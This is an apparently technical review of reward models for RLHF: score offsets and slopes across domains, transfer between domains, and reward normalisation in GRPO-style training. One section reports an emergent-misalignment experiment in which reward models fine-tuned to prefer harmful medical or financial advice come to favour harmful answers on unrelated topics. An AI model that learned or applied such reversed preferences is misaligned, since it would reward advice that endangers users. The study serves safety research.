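This can happen only if the general level of scores differs between problems. For example, one problem's correct and incorrect solutions might score 17 and 14, and another's 26 and 22. Both pairs are in the right order, but the second problem's wrong solution outscores the first problem's right one. So offsets can differ between problems in a single domain, at least when correctness is the criterion. If quality also includes sound reasoning, part of the difference may reflect real differences in quality, since a wrong solution with one arithmetic slip can contain better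 reasoning than a lucky guess. The overlap is also larger than it would be for typical wrong solutions, because the comparison uses the highest-scoring ones.

Peng and colleagues measured comparability across prompts more directly. They took 948 responses from chat logs, classified users' reactions as positive or negative, and estimated how often a randomly chosen response with a positive reaction outscored one with a negative reaction. This statistic, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is 50% for chance and 100% for perfect separation. Most of the comparisons are between responses to different prompts, so arbitrary offsets between prompts' scores lower the AUC.

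Their own reward models did better than several trained on preference pairs. They attribute this to training on a single scale of user satisfaction. But the training labels came from the same kind of user reaction as the test labels, so their models would have an advantage in predicting those reactions even if every reward model had equally comparable score levels.

Calculating the AUC separately within and between domains would test for an offset. Suppose responses that users received well outscore those they received badly 80% of the time within both chat and code. If well-received code outscores badly received chat only 60% of the time, while well-received chat outscores badly received code 93% of the time, the scores for code are too low relative to chat. As with ratings, this conclusion assumes that users apply the same standard in both domains.

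### What people prefer and what helps them

Responses are often meant to help someone do something, but they are usually judged by human preference. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) measured both helpfulness and preference for the same responses. The researchers gave 126 people step-by-step plans for 300 maths and trivia questions, with two plans per question. Participants first said which plan they thought would help more, then followed one chosen at random. The researchers measured how much each plan helped by combining accuracy and speed, adjusted for the participants' skill.

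The first two rows of the table are averages over six reward models.

| | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models choose the plan that people prefer | 58% | 63% |
| Reward models choose the plan that helps more | 56% | 52% |
| People prefer the plan that helps more | 52% | 56% |

Compared with a chance rate of 50%, individual reward models scored the more helpful plan higher 51% to 60% of the time in mathematics and 51% to 53% in trivia. In trivia, their scores matched people's preferences more often than they matched which plan actually helped, while in mathematics they matched both at similar rates. The scores could therefore be measuring something different in each domain. But the published percentages imply only about 150 questions per domain, which gives each model's rate a standard error of roughly four percentage points, so the difference between domains is only suggestive.

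The gap between which plans people prefer and which plans help them is better established. People did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they preferred, so the mismatch doesn't arise merely because different plans suit different people. In one question about a basketball player's average, most people preferred the plan that added up the season's points and then divided by the number of games. Only 30% of those who followed it answered correctly at the first attempt, while everyone who followed the game-by-game plan did.

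Simple features such as the number of steps and the overlap in wording with the question accounted for 37% of the variance in the models' preferences in mathematics and 58% in trivia, but almost none of the variance in how much the plans actually helped. A reward model could therefore agree with human choices, with equal coefficients in both domains, and still score plans highly when they merely look easy to follow.

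User reactions can also be a good measure of response quality in one domain and a misleading one in another. When a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, the user often complains. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 labels in which such complaints had been counted as evidence of a bad response, in a dataset of about 186,000. They then trained a second reward model without the corrections.

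| Accuracy on RM-Bench Normal | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the corrected labels | 79.3% | 75.6% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the corrections | 80.0% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Accuracy barely changed in chat, mathematics and code, but it fell by 62 points on requests that the model should refuse. The reward model trained on the uncorrected labels had learned to treat satisfying the user as good in every domain. An investigator who judged it by raw user reactions would have counted this as correct in every domain, even for requests that should be refused, where it was wrong.

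### Whether human labels measure one construct

If annotators mean different things by "helpful" in chat and in code, a reward model that reproduces their ratings perfectly will also measure a different construct in each domain. Ghafouri and colleagues propose several ways to check annotations, but most of them detect unstable answers. The table shows which of their methods can detect annotators who answer consistently but interpret the question differently.

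| Method | What the investigator examines | Finds stable differences in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal consistency | One person's ratings of the same item at different times | No |
| Framing consistency | Ratings of the same content in different words | No |
| Order consistency | Choices when the two responses swap places | No |
| Cross-item consistency | One person's ratings of several items about the same value | No |
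| DIF analysis | Ratings from different groups, matched on the construct | Yes |
| Factor analysis across groups | Whether ratings of several items have the same structure | Yes |
| Cognitive interviews | How annotators explain the criteria they used | Yes |

The cheapest version of their programme only repeats some items and adds 5% to 10% to the cost of annotation. The methods that can find differences in meaning belong to a research-grade version, which includes interviews with 10 to 20 annotators and adds at least 50% to the cost. DIF analysis also requires an anchor to match on, for human ratings as well as reward scores.

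The consistency checks are still useful, because unstable labels weaken any criterion. In PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations, one annotator gave the same greeting and reply 10, 50 and 100 points on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. Ratings within a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The rate was 5.0% for an innocuous question about bank executives and 24.2% for a request to override a reactor's safety systems. The reliability of human labels can thus vary with the subject, and this alone may cause a reward model's coefficient to vary.

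They split annotators at the median of an inconsistency measure, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. They also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who applied this filter to safety data but not to chat data would make the human standard stricter only for safety, and a reward model trained on both sets of ratings could then learn an offset between the two domains.

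The 18.6% figure may be too high. A simulation in the paper's appendix repeatedly draws five annotators per prompt. Compared with draws from all annotators, draws from only the consistent half changed the majority verdict for 17 prompts, and draws from only the inconsistent half changed it for 11. If the 18.6% combines both counts, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts. Drawing from a random half would probably also change some close verdicts, but the published comparison doesn't include a random half.

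The inconsistency measure may also partly separate people who judge the topic of a prompt from people who judge its severity. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within a harm theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random. But prompts in one theme can differ in severity. An annotator who rates every privacy prompt at 80 will look consistent, while one who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones will look inconsistent. If so, the two groups are rating different constructs, and filtering would keep one meaning of "harmful" and discard the other.

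Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that many RLHF comparisons are of this kind. Comparing a working program with one that crashes is an example. This supports using human choices to test whether a reward model ranks such pairs correctly within each domain. It gives less support to a common scale across domains, since a judge can reliably prefer the working program to the broken one and a kind letter to a cruel one without having a stable view on which improvement is larger.

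Before using human ratings as the criterion, an investigator can check whether they mean the same thing in each domain. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking annotators about specific qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, instead of relying on one abstract term. If the same annotators also give an overall rating, a regression can estimate how much each quality contributes to it in each domain. Suppose overall ratings rise mainly with tone in chat and with accuracy in code. A reward model that weighted these qualities as people do in each domain would agree with them in both, but a score of 4 would mostly reflect tone for a chat reply and accuracy for a code fix.

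## Training a reward model in one domain and testing it in another

Transfer experiments train a reward model on preference pairs from one domain and measure how it ranks responses in others. If the reward score reflects the same quality in chat and code, a new preference learned from chat should carry over to code. If the score instead reflects tone in chat and accuracy in code, training on chat should mostly affect the model's chat rankings.

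### Learning to prefer harmful advice

The most striking transfer comes from an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which harmful behaviour learned in narrow training spreads to unrelated topics. Researchers first found it in language models. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) looked for it in two released reward models, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Qwen3-8B.

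Each training set had 1,000 questions about either medicine or personal finance. Each question had a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one, and the training labels marked the harmful answer as better. In one example, a two-year-old has had her first seizure during a fever. The sound answer tells the parent to have a doctor see her that day, while the harmful one plays down the need for care.

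The test used 799 new pairs on eight topics. A different language model generated them, so the reward models could not succeed by recognising the training generator's style. Before the extra training, both reward models preferred the sound answer in every pair. The table shows how often the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer afterwards. The last column shows a control, in which the reward model learned to prefer the more polite of two sound medical answers.

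| Topic | Trained on harmful medical advice | Trained on harmful financial advice | Trained on politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 99% | 97% | 22% |
| Financial | 83% | 100% | 3% |
| Home safety | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Legal | 97% | 100% | 13% |
| Sports | 95% | 98% | 10% |
| Career | 86% | 98% | 9% |
| Technology and security | 86% | 98% | 6% |
| Relationships | 55% | 90% | 2% |

On the seven topics missing from its training data, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 86% of pairs after medical training and 97% after financial training. A summary row in the paper gives 95% for the financial version, but the topic figures above it average 97%. For the Qwen-based reward model, the topic figures average 90% after medical training and 95% after financial training.

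The medical pairs contain nothing about home repairs or employment law, so training on them must have changed how the reward model scores some feature that harmful answers on all these topics share. That feature may be harm, but it could also be a reassuring tone. Puri and Prakash balanced the harmful training pairs for length and hedging, and included both advice to do something dangerous and advice to skip something necessary. The politeness control made the reward model score the harmful answer higher in only 9.5% of pairs overall, so tone probably explains a small part of the reversal.

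The researchers also trained the underlying language models on the same pairs. Supervised fine-tuning used only the harmful answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, used both answers in each pair. They counted a model as preferring the harmful answer if it gave that answer a higher average log-probability per token.

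| Share of pairs in which the model prefers the harmful answer | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Language model before training | 25% | 23% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54–56% | 46–47% |
| After DPO | 67–71% | 30–31% |
| Reward model after training | 88–98% | 92–96% |

Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable to this kind of reversal than DPO, but the comparison is not quite fair. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the original language model, while the test used the final probabilities, which also reflect the original model's preferences. DPO could therefore have shifted every pair towards the harmful answer and still left most of them below the threshold.

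### Where the reversal stops

Advice on eight topics covers a much narrower range than chat, code and proofs. The harmful preference spread less to eight open-ended questions from earlier research on language models, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. In pairs of answers to these questions, the Llama-based reward model preferred the harmful one 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training. After financial training, the rate was 90% for a question about a husband and 3% for one about historical figures.

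The reversal did not appear on *RewardBench 2*. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 78.1% to 75.4% after medical training and to 72.1% after financial training. Accuracy in safety fell further, from 96.3% to 85.3% after medical training and to 89.8% after financial training, but remained far above the 25% expected from guessing.

After the training, correct mathematical solutions still usually score higher than incorrect ones. They would score lower if one quality determined the scores everywhere and the training had reversed it, so the training reversed something narrower than quality in general. The network could still rely on a shared quality and have learned to reverse it only when someone asks for advice. Either way, the near-complete transfer between advice topics is poor evidence about mathematics or code.

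### The same order on a different scale

The test only measures which of two answers to the same question scores higher, so even perfect transfer of a preference would not reveal the offsets and slopes. The politeness control shows that the scale can change greatly while the order stays mostly the same. Sound answers originally scored an average of 37 points higher than harmful ones. After politeness training, the average gap was only 3 points, but sound answers still scored higher in 90.5% of pairs.

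The lead also shrank unevenly:

| Average lead of the sound answer | Medical | Relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.9 | 43.6 |
| After politeness training | 2.0 | 4.3 |

Both rows use the same answers, so the differences in quality are the same in both. If the slopes had been equal across topics both before and after training, the two leads would have shrunk by the same factor. Instead, the medical lead fell from about four-fifths of the relationships lead to less than half of it. At least one version of the reward model therefore lacks slope invariance, or its score mixes quality with something else, such as politeness. We can tell this without knowing how a quality gap between medical answers compares with one between answers about relationships.

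The harmful training also changed the scale of the scores before it changed their order. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the Llama-based reward model scored sound answers an average of between 8 and 9 points higher than harmful ones, down from 37, but it preferred the harmful answer in only 3% to 8% of pairs. By the end of training, the spread of scores had also shrunk by a factor of three to six in every subset of *RewardBench 2*. A developer who fine-tunes a reward model on one domain could therefore change the size of its rewards in all the others and see little change in accuracy.

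A transfer experiment could examine the scale directly by training two copies of a reward model on the same chat pairs, with labels that give the better reply a 73% chance of winning in one copy and 88% in the other. The score gaps in chat should be twice as large in the second copy. If the gaps between good and bad code fixes also doubled, the slopes in the two domains would have changed by the same factor, though they might still be unequal.

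### From mathematics to code and law

Ordinary transfer experiments cover more distant domains, but a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a large drop even between two datasets of helpfulness preferences. A reward model trained on HelpSteer3 was 79.3% accurate on that dataset and 61.0% accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness data. A model trained on Anthropic's data was 72.6% accurate there, so about 7 points of the drop reflect a harder test and about 12 reflect training on a different dataset. The datasets differ in their prompts, response styles and annotators. If a researcher trains a model on chat data from one source and tests it on code data from another, any drop in accuracy will combine the effects of such differences with the effect of switching from chat to code.

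Some evidence suggests that process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the whole response, transfer well from mathematics to code. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) found that process reward models trained on mathematics selected code about as well as those trained on code. The mathematics and code responses that the mathematics-trained model selected also resembled each other more than unselected ones did. The model may have been detecting careful reasoning in both domains, or just a similar way of laying out an answer.

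*GPRM* (2026) reports that a process reward model aimed at mathematical reasoning had an accuracy of 0.71 on mathematics, 0.65 on code and 0.58 on difficult science questions. Six other reward models in the comparison scored between 0.53 and 0.59 on the same science questions, so the low science score does not necessarily mean that transfer failed.

Transfer looks much weaker outside technical subjects. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a small language model write 16 solutions to each multiple-choice question. They took a majority vote over the answers, then repeated the vote with each solution weighted by the lowest score a process reward model gave any of its steps. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the weighting added for two process reward models trained on mathematics.

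| Subject | Math-Shepherd | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Law | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| History | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| Philosophy | −0.13 | +0.34 |

Zeng and colleagues further trained a mathematics reward model on solutions from many subjects. They report that it beat the majority vote in law by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, so there was room for improvement in law. But the extra training could have taught the model some law as well as a new standard of reasoning. A reward model that hasn't learned a legal rule can't detect a step that misstates it, even if good reasoning means the same thing in law as in mathematics. Failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that reward models measure different constructs in the two subjects.

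A reward model can also transfer well because it measures something other than correctness. *ContextPRM* (2025) improved results outside mathematics by training a process reward model to judge whether each step follows coherently from its context, instead of whether it is correct. Coherence is easier to recognise across subjects, but an argument can be coherent and wrong. Xu and colleagues found that reward models often don't need the question to score a mathematical solution, which raises the same concern.

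Training a reward model on several domains together can make it worse. *RM-OPD* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their judgments. Training one on a mixture of three specialist domains lowered its accuracy on chat pairs from 59.4% to 58.1%. Training a specialist for each domain and then combining them raised accuracy from the same 59.4% to 61.0%. *RM-OPD* attributes the drop to interference between domains and sparse feedback during training. We would expect interference if the domains required different standards, but the differences in accuracy are small.

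### Training for transfer

Developers can also try to make a reward model's preferences carry over to new domains. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train one network with two output heads. One learns from preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other predicts ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity. With 400,000 preference pairs, adding the ratings raised the preference head's accuracy from 72.1% to 76.0% on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On two outside benchmarks, its accuracy rose from 73.4% to 83.2% on HHH-Alignment and from 71.2% to 73.4% on MT-Bench.

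The larger gain on HHH-Alignment suggests that the attributes helped the network learn features that matter beyond its preference data. However, the ratings came with responses that the ordinary reward model never saw, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept only rated responses that were already in the preference data. They then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 405 responses to prompts from another dataset. Joint training still led to better selections, as judged by a larger reward model.

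These gains are all in ranking, and the preference head's offsets remain undetermined.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, a method that aims more directly at a common representation. It needs preference labels in the source domain but only unlabelled responses in the target domain. One head of the network learns the source preferences. A second head, the critic, estimates how far apart the network's representations of the two domains are, and the network learns to reduce that distance. By the end of training, the critic should be unable to distinguish responses from the two domains.

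| Transfer | Source labels only | With DIAL | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese (accuracy) | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Formal to noisy internet text (accuracy) | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.727 |
| Short argument fragments to full essays (rank correlation) | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL matched a reward model trained on labels in the target language when transferring between languages. It closed only about a seventh of the gap when transferring from fragments to essays, where a simpler method that also trained the network to generate the preferred source responses did slightly better, at 0.562. Fragments and essays both involve judging student arguments, so transfer from chat to proofs could well be harder. Wu and Choudhury leave highly divergent tasks to future work.

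They also prove a bound on the error in the target domain:

target error ≤ source error + (K / 2) × W,

where W is the distance between the two domains' distributions of prompts and responses, and K limits how quickly the score can change. The bound uses a single true reward function for both domains, so it assumes the shared construct that an invariance test would have to establish.

DIAL can also fail by matching the wrong things. In Wu and Choudhury's example, the odd item out is a vegetable among fruit in the source task and a fruit among vegetables in the target task. The network could make the domains look alike by representing the target's vegetables like the source's fruit. But it could instead match fruit with fruit and learn the rule "not fruit", which picks the wrong items in the target.

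Matching the domains' representations too closely causes a different problem. The score is a linear function of the representation, so if the representations have identical distributions in both domains, the scores will too. Suppose 80% of a policy's chat replies are good but only 40% of its code fixes are. If 80% of chat replies score above some threshold, 80% of code fixes will as well, and at least half of those fixes will be bad. The matching would hide the fact that the policy is worse at code than at chat. Translation largely avoids this problem because the translated answers have roughly the same mix of quality as the originals.

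## Differences of offset and slope in RLHF training

A reward model's scores determine both which responses RLHF favours and how far it moves the policy. In the standard form of RLHF, a difference in offset between domains doesn't change the optimal policy, but a difference in slope does. Offsets still matter when developers compare scores across prompts, or when the domain depends on the policy's response.

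### How the score determines the policy

For each prompt, standard RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

average score − β × KL(π, π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the language model as it was before RLHF. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the policy's responses y. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they diverge, so β determines how strongly training penalizes differences from the reference.

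*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β × [ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1] + λ = 0,

and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all possible responses.

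Adding a constant c to every score for a prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z by exp(c / β), and these factors cancel. So the offsets that preference training leaves undetermined don't affect this optimum. Multiplying the scores by a slope a does affect it, because exp(r / β) becomes exp(a × r / β), which is the same as replacing β with β / a.

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give two responses, the better one has a reward one point higher, and β is 0.5. The log-odds of the better response are then 1 / 0.5 = 2, which is a probability of 0.88. The table gives the results for domains where the same difference in quality produces a larger or smaller difference in reward.

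| Slope | Effective β | Probability of the better response | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

The developer chose one β, but the policy trains as if each of the three domains had a different one. With a slope of 2, the policy almost never gives the worse response, while with a slope of 0.5 it gives that response more than a quarter of the time. The slope also multiplies the reward model's errors. If the reward model mistakenly ranks the worse response first by the same margin, the policy gives that response 98% of the time with a slope of 2 and 73% of the time with a slope of 0.5.

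Preference data can easily produce slopes this different. In the earlier example, 90% of judges agreed about two mathematical solutions and 65% about two stories, which gave fitted reward gaps of 2.20 and 0.62. With β at 0.5, the policy would choose the better solution 99% of the time and the better story 78%. Staying closer to the reference may be sensible caution when people disagree about what is better, but not when the slope comes from an accident of data collection, such as drawing more candidates per prompt for code than for chat.

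The formula assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the policy can adjust to each prompt separately. In practice, policies share parameters between domains, training stops before the optimum, and some developers drop the KL penalty. Slopes then affect training through the size of the updates. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each sampled response changes the parameters in proportion to its score, so a domain with a steeper slope has more influence over the shared network.

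Offsets cancel in these updates too, but only on average over many samples. If two responses score 6 and 4, the update raises the probability of both, and only the difference between the two increases is informative. If they score 1 and −1, it raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second. With only a few samples per prompt, a large offset adds noise, which is a practical reason to normalise scores even when the optimum does not depend on their level.

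### Where offsets change the result

In *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give an example of offsets between two kinds of data. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and averaged its scores.

| Data | Preferred responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −1.39 | −2.26 |
| Harmlessness | −4.15 | −5.23 |

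In both rows, the preferred responses score about a point higher on average than the rejected ones, and pairwise accuracy is nearly the same, at 74.4% for helpfulness and 73.2% for harmlessness. But the average rejected response in the helpfulness data scores almost two points higher than the average preferred response in the harmlessness data. A developer who kept every response scoring above −3 for further training would keep mostly helpfulness data, including many responses that people had rejected.

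Some of the difference may be impact, meaning a real difference in quality. Many of the harmlessness prompts try to provoke bad behaviour, and both responses to such a prompt may be poor. Ouyang and colleagues did not have people rate the two sets on a common scale, so we cannot tell from the averages how much of the difference comes from quality and how much from a faulty offset.

They warn that such scores will make a policy more helpful but less harmless, whether developers filter responses or use reinforcement learning. The warning is sound for filtering with one threshold. It doesn't follow for KL-regularised RLHF if the offset depends only on the prompt, because responses to harmlessness prompts don't compete with responses to helpfulness prompts.

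Offsets can also distort averages. Suppose chat scores average 5 and code scores average 0, with no difference in quality. A batch that is 80% chat averages 4, and one that is half chat averages 2.5. A developer watching the average could mistake this change in the mix of prompts for a decline in the policy. Comparing two policies on the same prompts avoids this, although a domain with a steep slope will still dominate the comparison.

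The most direct effect on RLHF occurs when the response determines the domain. For example, a user who asks how to rename 500 photos could get a short script or a list of menu commands. If the reward model has different offsets for code and prose, the difference does not cancel in a comparison of the two responses, even though they answer the same prompt.

Reward models can also score the same content several points apart in different languages. Suppose the reference policy replies in a second language 1% of the time, and those replies score 2 points higher without being any better. With β at 0.5, RLHF multiplies the odds of a reply in that language by exp(2 / 0.5), or about 55, raising its probability from 1% to 36%. Subtracting the prompt's average score would not help, because the same average is subtracted from replies in both languages. The developer would have to correct each score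 for the language of the reply.

### Normalising over a mixed batch

Developers often rescale scores during training to keep the updates stable. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, trained policies on questions from dozens of academic subjects. They rescaled the rewards in each batch by subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

If the batch mixes domains, this can turn a harmless offset into a lower slope. Suppose half the batch is chat with a mean of 5, half is code with a mean of 0, and scores within each domain have a standard deviation of 1. The two means each lie 2.5 points from the overall mean, so the variance of the whole batch is

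1 + 2.5² = 7.25,

and its standard deviation is 2.69. Dividing by 2.69 shrinks every difference between two responses to 37% of its size. Normalising either domain alone would have left the differences unchanged. In the example with β at 0.5, a one-point lead now gives the better response a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.88.

The differences shrink by the same factor in both domains, but that factor depends on the mix of chat and code in the batch. In a batch with 90% chat and 10% code, they shrink to 55% of their original size, and in a batch of only chat they don't shrink. The strength of the training signal therefore changes from batch to batch for reasons unrelated to the responses.

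Su, Yu and colleagues were less exposed to this problem because their rewards lie between 0 and 1, which limits the size of the offsets. If the policy answers 80% of questions correctly in one subject and 20% in another, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4 within each subject and 0.5 in a batch with equal numbers of questions from both. Pooling therefore preserves 80% of the signal. Offsets can be arbitrarily large when a reward model's scores are unbounded.

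Subtracting each prompt's mean score before pooling makes training insensitive to differences of offset. In its RLHF experiments, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) samples four responses per prompt, subtracts their mean score and then divides by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch. Differences of slope remain, because every domain has the same divisor. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) warns that when rewards differ in scale or variance between contexts, naive normalisation can reweight the data towards contexts with high variance.

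### Normalising within each prompt

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, also removes differences in slope. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and replaces each score with an advantage:

advantage = (score − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If a domain multiplies every score by a positive slope and adds an offset, the offset cancels in the numerator and the slope cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the advantages are the same as if every domain had the same offset and slope.

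*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relates the two steps to the RLHF optimum. Subtracting the mean fixes the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation s changes the effective β. The division gives a slope of 1 / s, so the effective β for the original scores is s × β. (The paper's formula has β / s, which reverses the effect.) Each prompt therefore gets its own β, which is lowest where the scores are closest together.

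In an invented example of the problem, chat scores are 5 + 1 × quality and code scores are 0 + 0.5 × quality. Each prompt has two responses, and those for the second code prompt are almost equally good.

| | Chat prompt | First code prompt | Second code prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0.1, −0.1 |
| Score | 6, 4 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.05, −0.05 |
| Score minus the prompt's mean | 1, −1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.05, −0.05 |
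| Then divided by the prompt's standard deviation | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Or divided by the domain's standard deviation | 1, −1 | 1.41, −1.41 | 0.14, −0.14 |

Subtracting the mean removes the offset but leaves the code signal at half strength. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation corrects the first code prompt but exaggerates the trivial quality difference in the second, which now counts as much as a large one. If the developer used these values as rewards with β at 0.5, the slightly better answer to the second prompt would have a probability of 0.98, compared with 0.55 from the raw scores.

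*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses per prompt, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the score gap. With larger groups, it also keeps the relative sizes of gaps within a prompt, but not how gaps compare between prompts. Equal slopes across prompts would preserve that comparison, so GRPO removes the effects of unequal slopes without achieving slope invariance.

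The distribution of advantages can still differ in shape between tasks. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) examines this for rewards of 0 or 1. Its policy answered about 48% of physics questions, 39% of mathematics questions and 16% of instruction-following prompts correctly. The paper's formula gives groups with these success rates a skewness of 0.08, 0.45 and 1.86. In a typical physics group, a correct response has an advantage of about 1.0 and an incorrect one about −1.0. In instruction following, the advantages are about 2.3 and −0.4, so each of the few correct responses produces a much larger update.

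In practice, dividing by the standard deviation often makes little difference to results. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared GRPO with and without the division on simulated control tasks and found mean scores within 0.003 of each other at every batch size, except in one setting of a pendulum task, where the version with the division did worse. The paper attributes this to the division giving start states whose returns barely vary as much weight as those from which there is most to learn. It also notes that binary rewards limit this effect. In a group of up to 16 responses with both successes and failures, the standard deviation is between 0.24 and 0.5, so the division changes the relative weight of two prompts by at most a factor of about two. Scores from a reward model can be arbitrarily close together, so this limit does not apply to them.

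Centring gives every prompt an average of zero, so it also erases impact, the real differences in average quality between domains. Kim and colleagues describe another way to set the zero, in which "I don't know" always earns a reward of 0, correct answers earn more and incorrect answers earn less. "I don't know" then acts as a psychometric anchor. Other responses are scored relative to it, so a domain where most responses are wrong still has a negative average.

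Like any anchor, this one requires an assumption, in this case that "I don't know" is an equally good response on every task. But it's a poor response to a simple sum and a fairly good one to a request for bomb-making instructions. The method also doesn't fix the slopes, because it doesn't determine how far above zero a correct answer should score. Kim and colleagues note that the penalties must be carefully calibrated.

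### Scaling each domain separately

A compromise is to subtract each prompt's mean but divide by a standard deviation computed over a whole domain. *GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train language models on long documents. Its data contain nine types of task, each scored by its own automatic measure, such as exact match for finding a fact, a ranking score for ordering items and word overlap for summaries.

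They point out that dividing by the prompt's standard deviation inflates the advantages for very easy and very hard prompts, while omitting the division lets tasks with high variance dominate. They instead divide by the root mean square of the standard deviations of all the prompts in a task, so the advantages keep their relative sizes across prompts within that task, as in the last row of the table above.

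Lv and colleagues compared the methods by calculating the average absolute advantage in each task. The coefficient of variation of these averages across tasks, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.54 with centring alone, 0.34 with GRPO and 0.18 with their divisor. Their method therefore makes the size of the training signal more even across tasks, as intended, but this doesn't show that equal advantages reflect equal differences in quality.

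Scaling by domain restores equal slopes only if quality varies equally in every domain. In the last row of the table above, it overcorrects. The first code prompt has the same difference in quality as the chat prompt but receives 1.41 times the signal, because the other code prompt had nearly equal answers. If a policy's code fixes are all about equally good and its chat replies vary in quality, the method will magnify small differences in code.

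The full method modestly raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on six long-document benchmarks, from 62.2 with GRPO to 63.0. The method also gives more weight to rare successes on hard prompts, so the scaling may not account for all of the 0.8-point gain.

Su, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *MedGRPO*, report a far larger effect in training a model to interpret medical videos. When the model had to locate instruments, its median overlap with the correct region was about 0.5 on one dataset and 0.12 on another. They converted each score to

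1 / (1 + exp(−3 × (score − median) / interquartile range)),

with a separate median and interquartile range for each combination of dataset and task. A median performance then earns 0.5 everywhere, and a performance half an interquartile range above the median earns 0.82. Without this step, training collapsed. Accuracy on a surgical safety assessment was 0.020, compared with 0.896 for the full method, and the overlap score for locating instruments was 0.010 instead of 0.202.

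Su, Choudhuri and colleagues attribute the collapse to the larger rewards on easy datasets. That explanation is incomplete, because they used GRPO with its usual division by the standard deviation, so GRPO already cancelled any fixed offset or slope that a dataset applied to the whole reward. The conversion must have helped in some other way.

One possible explanation is that the conversion interacts with the penalty for badly formatted answers, which multiplies the reward by 0.4. If the raw overlap is zero, a wrong answer gets zero reward whether or not it is well formatted. After the conversion, a wrong answer gets slightly more than zero, so the penalty lowers the reward for a badly formatted one. This could explain why the localisation tasks collapsed without the conversion, while the score for describing a marked region of the video barely changed (3.47 without it and 3.44 with it).

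Scaling by dataset also appears in Yu, Tong and colleagues' *ReCal* (2026), which trains a policy to decide which language model should handle a question. It first normalises each part of the reward, such as correctness and formatting, within its group of responses. *GDPO* (2026) recommends the same step because normalising only the sum loses distinctions. GRPO gives two responses with total rewards of 0 and 1 the same advantages as two with totals of 0 and 2, even if the response scoring 2 succeeded on two criteria instead of one. Normalising each part separately puts the criteria on a similar scale within a prompt, which is a separate problem from putting domains on one scale.

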